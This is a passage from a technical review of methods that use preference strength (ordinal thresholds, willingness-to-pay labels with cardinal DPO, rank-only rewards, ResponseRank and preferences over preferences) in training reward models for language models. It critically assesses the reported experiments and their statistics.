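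| Predictor | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal model | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Always "tie" | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
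| Right winner in 80% of decided pairs, always "slightly better" | 27% | 71% | 91% | 1.15 |

Predicting a tie for every pair would beat all three models whose thresholds were fitted afterwards. This points to a problem with the fitting, since thresholds set far enough apart would have predicted a tie every time. The team fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models, and a network usually separates pairs it has memorised more widely than new ones. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on fresh pairs would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these three models lack information about strength.

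The last row, however, shows that a predictor that ignores strength and picks the right winner 80% of the time scores almost as well as the ordinal model. The ordinal model may well predict some strength, but most of its score could come from picking the right winner. A better test would take only the pairs where it did so and count how often it distinguished "slightly better" from "much better".

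Afsharrad and colleagues elsewhere report much higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one level, on the HelpSteer3 validation set. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs to learn from. Its labels are also easier to get nearly right because, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted, they mostly cluster around "better". A model that always predicts "better" is within one level on every decided pair whose winner it gets right. The two sets of figures therefore don't conflict, and the higher ones don't necessarily show finer judgment of strength.

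### Moving every label by one level

To test robustness, the team corrupted the HelpSteer2 training labels by moving them one level up or down at random. Even with every pair selected for corruption, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. On RM-Bench, it was 64.7%, compared with 65.4% for clean labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as systematic noise and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb annotators' biases. But a biased annotator would err in one direction, for example by calling every "better" answer "much better". Random moves up and down mostly cancel out, leaving little bias for the thresholds to absorb.

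Moving a label by one level also never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes a tie or "better", and "much better" stays the same or becomes "better". The labels still keep some information about strength, since pairs originally at levels 1, 2 and 3 end up at average levels of 1, 2 and 2.5. When the team instead replaced half the labels with random ones, which reversed many preferences, RewardBench accuracy fell to 75.7%.

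So accuracy on these benchmarks depends heavily on the direction of each preference and hardly at all on whether a pair is labeled 1 or 2. The test only blurs strength, so it can't show whether strength contributes anything. A developer could find out by keeping each pair's winner and shuffling the strengths among the pairs. If accuracy still didn't change, the strength labels would have added nothing to it.

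With 75% of labels shifted, RewardBench accuracy was 80.8%, nearly 4 points lower than with all of them shifted. Shifting more labels should not improve accuracy, so much of that gap is probably random variation in training. Most of the differences between losses in the earlier comparison are no larger than this gap, so they may also be random variation.

### The size of mistakes

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the ordinal model's errors on RewardBench with those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. The ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly and the plain model 433. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 points for the ordinal model, a reduction of 87%. The team concluded that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

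The error count doesn't depend on the unit, so it is reasonable evidence for the ordinal model, though only from one pair of training runs. The 87% reduction is harder to interpret because the team measured these leads in each model's raw reward points, and only the ordinal model had a penalty that restrained its scale. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without changing any rankings.

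The largest errors suggest that a difference in units explains much of the result. They reached about 20 points in the plain model and 2.5 in the ordinal one, a factor of 8, and the average errors differ by a similar factor. Comparing the severity of the errors would require dividing each model's errors by its typical gap between two answers, but the team doesn't report that gap for the plain model.

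## Willingness to pay as a direct measure of preference strength

Methods that use margins, weights, soft labels or thresholds all have to convert a strength word into a number. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for a number directly, the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay, and survey people about it to value things that have no market price. Money has an agreed unit, which strength words lack. People can also all prefer the same answer but be willing to pay little for it, so in principle willingness to pay measures how much the difference matters to them rather than how consistently they choose.

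### Trade-offs between prompts

Developers have to choose between whole models, and a change that improves some answers often worsens others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, and each of these improvements is worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A's improvement is worth 250 times as much as B's two combined.

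They prove with a two-prompt example that binary choices can't settle such cases in general. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their binary labels would be identical no matter how many they collected. An algorithm that uses only those labels must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

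Strength labels could settle some of these contests, but not one between a single "much better" win and two "slightly better" wins, because the result depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. Whitfill and Slocum reject rating scales for this reason.

The proof matters only if training involves trade-offs between prompts. If training could produce the best answer to every prompt, both developers would want the same model, and binary choices would identify it. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs rose. Some of these may not be real trade-offs, since the loss on a held-out pair also rises when the annotator chose the worse answer and training shifts the model toward the better one.

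The proof also assumes that each label is a noiseless report of which answer is better. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that many noisy comparisons by one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. But preference datasets pool comparisons from many people, often only one from each. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 20% prefer B by 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 58.5% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.4 units on average. A would win just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.34 units.

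Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss when each person gives one comparison. Suppose someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time. In the worst case, any method then obtains less than 40% of the best achievable average utility.

### From payments to rewards

If w is the payment for moving from the worse answer to the better one, the training loss is

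loss = (r_better − r_worse − w)²

As in regression on ratings, the best fit is an average. If three people would pay $1, $2 and $6 for the same improvement, the best-fitting difference is 3, even though all three chose the same answer. Whitfill and Slocum also adapt this loss to train a language model directly, as DPO does, and call the result cardinal DPO.

If a developer had payments for every possible pair of answers, maximizing the fitted reward would provably always select the best available model. The proof assumes honest answers, a common unit, and utility that is linear in money, so that a $5 improvement is worth exactly five times a $1 improvement.

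To get a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem about which changes to the rewards preserve a developer's preferences between models. The developer may add a different constant for each prompt, but must multiply all the rewards by the same positive number. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each of the five annotators uses five different multipliers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

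The rescaling works if a standard deviation represents the same importance for every annotator. It would then correct for one annotator being richer than another or more inclined to name large amounts. But suppose one annotator mostly judges medical answers and has a standard deviation of $20, while another mostly judges small talk and has a standard deviation of $2. After rescaling, a $20 medical correction and a $2 improvement to a joke both count as 1. Giving the annotators random samples of the same prompts would prevent this error, though rescaling would still erase any real difference in how much they care.

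### The payments

The dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labellers, made the judgments. They estimated informally that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing an answer.

Whitfill and Slocum collected some labels as amounts of money and others as values relative to a reference improvement, whose value they set at 1. The second method is a form of magnitude estimation. They combined both kinds of label to get a larger dataset.

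The values for two sample pairs look sensible. One annotator valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. Another pair, valued at 0.13, had two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal than the other. Most people would agree that the first improvement is larger, but it is harder to judge whether it is 49 times as large.

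Only one annotator judged each training pair. In a small separate check, annotators reached a "congruence" of about 67%, a term Whitfill and Slocum don't define. If it means choosing the same answer, random choices would match 50% of the time, and the check didn't measure how well annotators agreed on amounts. Annotators also earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

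### Three experiments

The first experiment tested whether payments predict a choice between whole models. In each of 401 cases, two models differed on only three prompts. An annotator chose an answer and named a payment for each prompt, then said which model was better overall. Whitfill and Slocum fitted a blend of the two models, once to the binary choices and once to the payments, and checked which model got more weight each time.

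The payments selected the preferred model in 90.3% of cases and the binary choices in 83.3%. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, because a model that wins on two prompts out of three usually also wins on total value. In those 48, the payments were right 44 times and the binary choices 16 times. These numbers add up to 60 because both methods counted as right when the annotator had no overall preference, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, the payments were right 32 times and the binary choices 4 times.

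This is the best evidence that the payments carry usable information about size. It resembles Thurstone's additivity test, which also checks whether values given separately add up to a judgment of the whole. But the same person supplied both the payments and the verdict, and may have kept them consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which would exaggerate the difference if the pilot cases are among the 401. They didn't test strength labels either, and coding "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1 might have settled many of the same 48 cases.

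The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model fine-tuned on the payment data scored pairs of answers from a large public dataset. Cardinal DPO trained on the exact difference between the scores, while ordinary DPO trained only on which score was higher. Cardinal DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter language model 50% more than ordinary DPO did, as measured by the same kind of score. It had improved the model more after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO had after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences.

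Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as binary labels. But neither the simulated payments nor the binary labels contained errors. This puts ordinary DPO at a disadvantage, because error-free choices show only which response is preferred, not by how much. The experiment shows how useful accurate magnitudes would be, but it does not test whether human payments are accurate.

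The third experiment trained the same language model on the human data. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the better answer in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
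| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 (Arena-Hard) | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as a shift of effort from style towards important pairs. The pattern fits their theory, but the evidence is weak. Random choice would favour the better answer half the time, so both models were at about chance overall and below it on substance. The results have no error bars. The two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so the style subset may have contained as few as nine pairs, and the drop on style may come from a single pair.

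Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the sampling error on each win rate is roughly 1 point. The 2.1-point gain is suggestive, but describing it as 55% more wins makes it sound more impressive than it is. The two models scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The setting β, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point, affected the results more than the choice of method did. At a β of 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the better answer in 65% of pairs and ordinary DPO in 50%. At 0.25, both did so in 34%. Cardinal DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO at every setting tested, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign of robustness. But because changing β alone moved cardinal DPO from 65% to well below chance, the results are a poor basis for measuring an advantage of a few points.

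The comparison also changes two things, because cardinal DPO adds both payments and a squared-error loss. The loss gives every pair a finite target, which can help by reducing overconfidence, as soft labels do. To separate the two effects, one could keep the same loss and either give every pair the same payment or shuffle the payments among pairs, but Whitfill and Slocum report neither control.

### Stated and real payments

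None of the annotators spent any money. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this matters little, citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few studies found much larger ratios, up to 25. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an update with 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate by a factor of two.

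A constant factor would be harmless, since dividing by the standard deviation removes it. In an addendum to the 2005 analysis, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) found that real payments typically had about 0.6 times the spread of stated payments. Rescaling would remove that difference too if it were the same for everyone.

But Murphy and colleagues found that exaggeration grows with the amount. In their simplest model, a stated payment of $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 corresponds to a real $10.24. The larger stated payment is 3.7 times the smaller, but the ratio of the real payments is only 2.6, so dividing both stated payments by the same number cannot correct them. Reward differences would therefore be too large for the most important improvements, relative to the rest. This evidence is indirect, because it compares studies of different goods and Murphy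 and colleagues warn that no theory explains the bias, but it concerns the ratios that payments are supposed to provide.

Linear utility is a reasonable approximation for small sums and a bad one for large sums. Suppose an annotator has $1,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Giving up $5 then reduces their utility 5.01 times as much as giving up $1, but giving up $500 reduces it 6.6 times as much as giving up $100. Payments would therefore understate the value of the most valuable improvements, and nobody can pay more than they have, even to avoid advice that could kill them. This error is opposite in direction to hypothetical bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

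The form also asks what the annotator would spend, while Whitfill and Slocum want to recover the developer's preferences. A healthy annotator may pay little to correct bad advice about a drug they will never take. Someone who wants dangerous instructions might pay a lot for an answer that the developer wants the model to refuse. A developer could ask annotators to imagine paying on behalf of the company or the public, but their answers would then be predictions of someone else's values.

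### Two arguments against Bradley-Terry rewards

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the payments with the reward differences implied by each trained model. On held-out pairs, the mean squared error was 56% lower for cardinal DPO than for ordinary DPO. They take this as evidence that payments carry information about preference strength that a Bradley-Terry model does not capture.

Squared error is sensitive to units. If payments were 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, its errors would be large even though the ratios were all correct. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as Bradley-Terry rewards. This corrects the most basic mismatch, that payments are in dollars and rewards are in log-odds.

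Much of the 56% advantage could arise because squared-error training pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, while DPO keeps pushing gaps apart. If the average squared payment is V, a model that predicts a difference of 0 for every pair has an error of V. A model whose predictions are as large as the payments on average, but unrelated to them, has an error of 2V. The first model's error is 50% lower, although neither model's predictions contain any information about the payments. The near-chance accuracy of both trained models makes this explanation more plausible. Reporting the correlation between predictions and payments, or multiplying the DPO predictions by whichever constant fits best, would show how much of the advantage comes from predicting the payments better.

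Whitfill and Slocum also count the shape of the payment distribution as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which they believe requires a logistic distribution. Pooled over annotators, the payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic.

The Bradley-Terry model does not require the true gaps between answers to follow any particular distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) write out its assumptions for preference data in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, and the logistic curve applies only to annotators' errors in perceiving those gaps. The model could fit the choices perfectly even if every pair in a dataset had a true gap of exactly 1.

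The shape of the payment distribution would matter under the additional assumption that each payment exactly reports the annotator's noisy impression, because adding logistic noise to the true gaps can't produce thinner tails than the noise itself has.

### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Whitfill and Slocum. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and doesn't need accurate reward differences or even accurate preference probabilities. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would then work equally well.

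To support this, they replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They trained both kinds of reward model on simulated annotations for six language models and two datasets, then used each to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier usually picked better answers, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

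This is a fair test of the claim for best-of-N sampling. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking is always optimal in that setting. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-N partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute for their 12,000 runs, so they have no results for reinforcement learning, where that guarantee does not hold.

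Comparing two models by total reward can pick the wrong model even if the reward model ranks answers correctly across prompts as well as within them. Suppose model 1's answers to two prompts have true rewards of 10 and 1, and model 2's have 6 and 4. Model 1 has the higher total, 11 against 10. A reward model that scores the 10 as 7 and gets the others right preserves the order of all four answers, but model 1's total falls to 8, below model 2's 10.

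The spacing between rewards also matters within one prompt. In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry rewards and a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10. After a transformation that flattens high rewards, the factor is 1.01, though the ranking is the same. In the paper's experiments, the flattened rewards produced better language models, which supports its warning that Bradley-Terry rewards are not automatically utilities.

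Razin and colleagues found that spacing affects the speed of training too. They squeezed the values of their ground-truth reward closer together without changing their order. A language model trained on this reward, which still ranked every pair correctly, improved more slowly than models trained on less accurate rewards with wider gaps. The best of those less accurate rewards ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. At first, some inaccurate rewards also worked better than the original ground-truth reward. These results count against relying on order alone, but they don't support using payments in particular, because wide gaps helped whether or not they were the right size.

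Some training methods need only the order of the rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the original model's answers to the same prompt. Any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves these ranks unchanged. Moving from the 20th to the 70th percentile counts the same on every prompt, whether it asks for a birthday poem or a drug dose. A developer who wants all prompts to count equally can use this method with binary choices, but making the drug dose count for more requires another source of information.

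Payments could give the language model magnitude information only if the training algorithm kept it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If two answers to a spelling prompt differ in reward by 0.2 and two answers to a medical prompt differ by 100, both pairs end up with values of +1 and −1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that leaving out the division preserves the scale of the differences, and reports that this improved results when rewards were noisy. A developer who paid annotators to provide amounts and then used standard GRPO would discard the difference between the two prompts before the language model could learn from it.

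## Ranking comparisons by strength instead of assigning numbers

Annotators can also compare two improvements and say only which is larger. They don't have to name an amount, and the developer doesn't have to convert a strength word into a number. One such judgment gives less information than a payment, but a large enough set of them can determine the relative sizes of all the improvements.

### How an order of differences can fix their sizes

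Suppose three answers to a prompt have utilities of 0, x and 1, where the 0 and 1 are conventions that set the zero point and the unit. If we know only the ranking of the answers, x can be anywhere between 0 and 1. But if we also know that the gap between the worst and middle answers is larger than the gap between the middle and best, then x > 1 − x, so x is above 0.5.

Adding more answers narrows the range. An annotator can recognise an answer with a utility of 0.5 because it is equally far from the worst answer and the best. If the step from this answer up to x is smaller than the step from x to the best answer, then x − 0.5 < 1 − x, so x is below 0.75. Each new answer at a halfway point halves the range again, so ten comparisons reduce it to about a thousandth of its original width.

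Ranking the differences between answers rules out some rescalings that ranking only the answers allows. For example, squaring utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 gives 0, 0.36 and 1. The answers keep their order, but the second step is now larger than the first instead of smaller. Squaring can therefore change the ranking of differences, so a scale that preserves this ranking passes Stevens's quick test for an interval scale.

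Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved the general result. If a person's comparisons meet certain conditions, there are utilities whose differences have exactly the order the person gave, and only the zero point and the unit remain free. The main conditions are these:

- The person can compare any two differences, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
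- Any two items have another item halfway between them.
- Steps in the same direction add up consistently. If A to B is no larger than D to E, and B to C is no larger than E to F, then A to C is no larger than D to F.
- Enough copies of any small step, laid end to end, cover any larger one.

If an annotator's comparisons don't add up consistently, no set of utilities fits them. A developer could check whether they do, much as Thurstone checked whether his distances were additive.

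Suppes and Winet also described how choices could reveal the order. An experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then lets her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her trade shows which improvement she considers larger, provided that no appliance makes another more or less useful. The planned experiment could only approximate a scale because its six appliances were too few to supply all the halfway points. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) identify the core of Suppes's view as the idea that utilities represent differences in preference but remain tied to choices.

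Reward-model data fall much further short of determining the sizes of the differences between answers. When each prompt has only two answers, no two differences share an answer, so differences can't be added together to get another one. If annotators rank the differences on three prompts from smallest to largest, sizes of 1, 2 and 3 fit the ranking as well as 1, 2 and 10. The differences can then be linked only through the reward model's scoring of similar answers similarly, as with binary choices.

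### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from such rankings without asking annotators to produce them. It ranks comparisons by a signal that may reflect preference strength, such as how quickly the annotator chose.

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by keeping each annotator's comparisons together.
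2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest. With response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. Add an artificial entry, the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking, with a fixed score of 0.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer, reproduce the ranking.

The training loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It fills the ranking from the top, and the probability that comparison i comes next is

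P(i next) = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Here s_i is the reward difference for comparison i, and the sum covers every entry not yet placed, including the anchor. Suppose three comparisons have reward differences of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the signal ranks them in that order. The probabilities of picking them in turn are 58%, 51% and 62%, so the full ranking has a probability of 18%. If the signal ranked the second comparison above the first, the ranking would have a probability of 10%, and training would push the reward differences of those two comparisons towards that order.

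The anchor lets the model learn which answer was preferred, because a comparison ranks above 0 only if the chosen answer scores higher. In a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can also include pairs that have no strength signal.

ResponseRank ranks choices by response time only within a group, such as one annotator's choices, and ignores how many seconds separate them. One annotator may need 10 seconds for an easy pair and another 60, so ResponseRank doesn't compare their times. An interruption can turn 20 seconds into 10 minutes, but within one annotator's ranking it only moves that comparison towards the bottom.

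The fitted sizes still depend on noise. Multiplying the three reward differences by 10 raises the probability of the ranking from 18% to 99%. Scaling the differences up further keeps raising it, so no sizes fit a ranking without conflicts best. The formula also assumes that rankings are as noisy as choices. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of annotators choose the better answer, and when two reward differences are 1 apart, the larger one ranks higher 73% of the time. Rankings based on real response times could be far noisier.

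### Checking gap sizes against known utilities

To measure whether a model has learned the sizes of gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC):

PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(Y)|, |û(X) − û(Y)|)

X and Y are two randomly drawn items, u is an item's true utility, and û is the model's score for it. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each preference, so the PDC is separate from accuracy. It is 1 when the score gaps are proportional to the true utility gaps and 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change it.

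A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct ratios, though. If three unconnected pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 and learned gaps of 6, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, but the largest learned gap is only 1.5 times the smallest instead of four times.

The formula requires true utilities, which no human preference dataset has. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest instead training a Bradley-Terry model on a full dataset and treating its utility gaps as true when testing models trained on less data. That would show how well a method recovers the Bradley-Terry gaps, but not whether those gaps are the right size.

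They therefore calculated the PDC on simulated data. A random neural network assigned utilities to items, and simulated annotators made 50 choices, responding faster when the utility gap was larger. Each of five groups of choices had its own response speed, to imitate fast and slow annotators. The table gives average PDCs over 100 runs.

| Simulated annotators | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
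|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The drift-diffusion model, from psychology, treats a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when one option is much better. ResponseRank helped least with this model, where the simulated times were noisiest. ResponseRank also raised accuracy on new pairs in all three settings, by 1.4 to 4.4 points.

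The last column reports the kind of control that the studies of strength-weighted losses and learned thresholds lacked. The control keeps the ranking loss and the winner of every comparison but randomly reassigns the response times. The PDC then falls to about half the Bradley-Terry figure, so the gain comes from the information in the response times, not from the ranking loss alone. But the simulation made response times depend on utility gaps, so it can't show that human response times depend on them too.

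Ranking comparisons by strength is safer than assigning them numbers when annotators work at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a model that converted each response time directly into a utility gap. When all annotators worked at the same speed and the conversion formula was exactly right, the model's PDC on noiseless data was 0.70, slightly above ResponseRank's 0.66. The model's PDC dropped to 0.23 when annotators worked at different speeds.

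### Three signals from human annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a test on human judgments from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers and marked their preference as clear or slight. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, ranked the pairs by different signals, and repeated each run 30 times. RewardBench 2 is a newer, harder version of the benchmark NVIDIA used.

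| Ranking signal | RewardBench 2 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other answer, and divides by four. For example, two clear votes and one slight vote for A, against one slight vote for B, give a score of 0.5. The score therefore combines votes with strength labels, and it uses four judgments per pair, while the Bradley-Terry model used one.

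The extra judgments don't fully explain the gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned the same agreement scores into soft labels, the benchmark score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Ranking pairs by agreement therefore worked better than converting agreement into probabilities. Shuffling half of the agreement scores pushed the ranking method below the Bradley-Terry baseline, so the order of the pairs mattered.

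Ranking pairs by stated strength beat ranking them in random order by 5.5 points, which suggests that the labels rank the gaps better than chance. Part of that lead may come from differences in training. A third of the pairs ranked by stated strength had no partner with a different label and so received ordinary Bradley-Terry training, while almost all the randomly ordered pairs went into rankings that could make the model worse. Stated strength beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the labels may mostly repeat what a reward model already learns from choices.

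Ranking comparisons by response time did no better than ordering them randomly. Within each annotator's work, response time had a typical correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The recorded time also included filling in other fields, such as written justifications, so a simpler form might produce a better signal.

### Rewards for simulated robots and cars

Kaufmann and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on three simulated robots and a driving task. They simulated both the choices and the strengths using the true reward. In each of 5,000 pairs of short recordings, they chose the recording with the higher reward, then ranked the pairs by the difference in reward. The table shows the final reward after training, with 95% intervals from five runs.

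| Task | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer (swimming) | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Highway merging | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

All four pairs of intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence. The driving result is the most interesting because the two reward models picked the better recording almost equally often (84.5% and 84.3% of cases), so ResponseRank's advantage there could come from estimating the size of reward gaps better. ResponseRank also stayed ahead on that task when the team added noise to the rewards. But the comparisons were ranked using the true reward, which no annotator can supply.

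### Preferences over preferences

Instead of inferring strength from a side signal, a developer can ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use each answer to set a margin. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

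loss = −log σ(d_strong − m), where m = d_weak, limited to the range 0 to 10

In their experiments, d is the reward difference that DPO derives from the language model's own probabilities. If the difference is 1 for the stronger pair and 2 for the weaker pair, the loss is 1.31, and training widens the stronger pair's difference. If the weaker pair's difference is only 0.5, the loss is 0.47. Training treats m as a fixed number at each step because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

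Unlike the Llama 2 margins, these margins don't require assigning a number to each strength label, and they change as the model learns. But they too set only a lower bound on a reward gap.

Chittepu and colleagues ranked preferences by strength without asking people to compare them. In the main experiment, they took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by language models, and called a preference stronger when its two scores were further apart. They then discarded the scores. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model, with win rates against ordinary DPO based on another reward model's judgments.

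| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation with score gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, paired at random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, each matched with weaker ones | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

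With random pairing, the order of the gaps worked at least as well as their numerical sizes. Both beat the constant margin, a control the Llama 2 ablation lacked, so the strength information helped beyond the effect of adding a margin. But a correlation of 0.36 means the model's gaps account for only about 13% of the variation in the score gaps, and those scores are themselves ratings by language models.

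In a control experiment, random strength labels lowered the win rates and correlations of both versions, so those gains depended on the real labels. But the accuracy of the version that matched each preference with weaker ones rose slightly, so strength information can't explain its 80% accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues attribute it to how that version selects pairs.

Random pairing also changes how often the model trains on each preference, because only the stronger preference in each comparison receives an update. At an average of four appearances each, a preference stronger than 90% of the others receives about 3.6 updates, and one stronger than only 10% receives about 0.4. The random-label control removes both this weighting and the informative margins, so it doesn't separate their effects. Using score gaps as weights gave a poor win rate, which suggests that weighting isn't the main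 cause.

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of randomly paired preferences from a sample of 5,000. Leaving out ties, its judgments matched the order of the UltraFeedback score gaps 75.4% of the time. Accuracy barely changed, but the resulting model won 62.2% of its contests against ordinary DPO, compared with 56.9% for a model that used the score gaps as margins.

### Ranking by difficulty or by importance

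Suppes and Winet's theorem applies regardless of what the ranked differences represent. If annotators' response times met all its conditions, they would yield an interval scale of whatever makes people choose quickly, which may have little to do with how much a choice matters.

Suppose one pair of answers differs by an obvious spelling mistake and another by a dangerous drug dose. An annotator may spot the spelling mistake in three seconds but need two minutes to check the dose. Annotators may also all agree about the spelling but split over the dose, because some don't know the right amount. Response time and agreement would then both rank the spelling correction as the stronger preference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people sometimes take longer over options they value highly but find hard to choose between, which would reverse the assumed link between faster choices and stronger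 preferences. Agreement has the same limitation as Thurstone's distances, since both measure how consistently people choose.

Asking about strength directly has the same problem if the question is about clarity. Chittepu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that a preference is stronger when the chosen answer is "clearly better". Their example of a strong preference is choosing a poem about dogs over one about cats when the prompt asked for dogs. By that definition, too, an obvious but trivial mistake can outrank a subtle and dangerous one. A developer could instead ask which mistake would do more harm, but neither team tested such a question.

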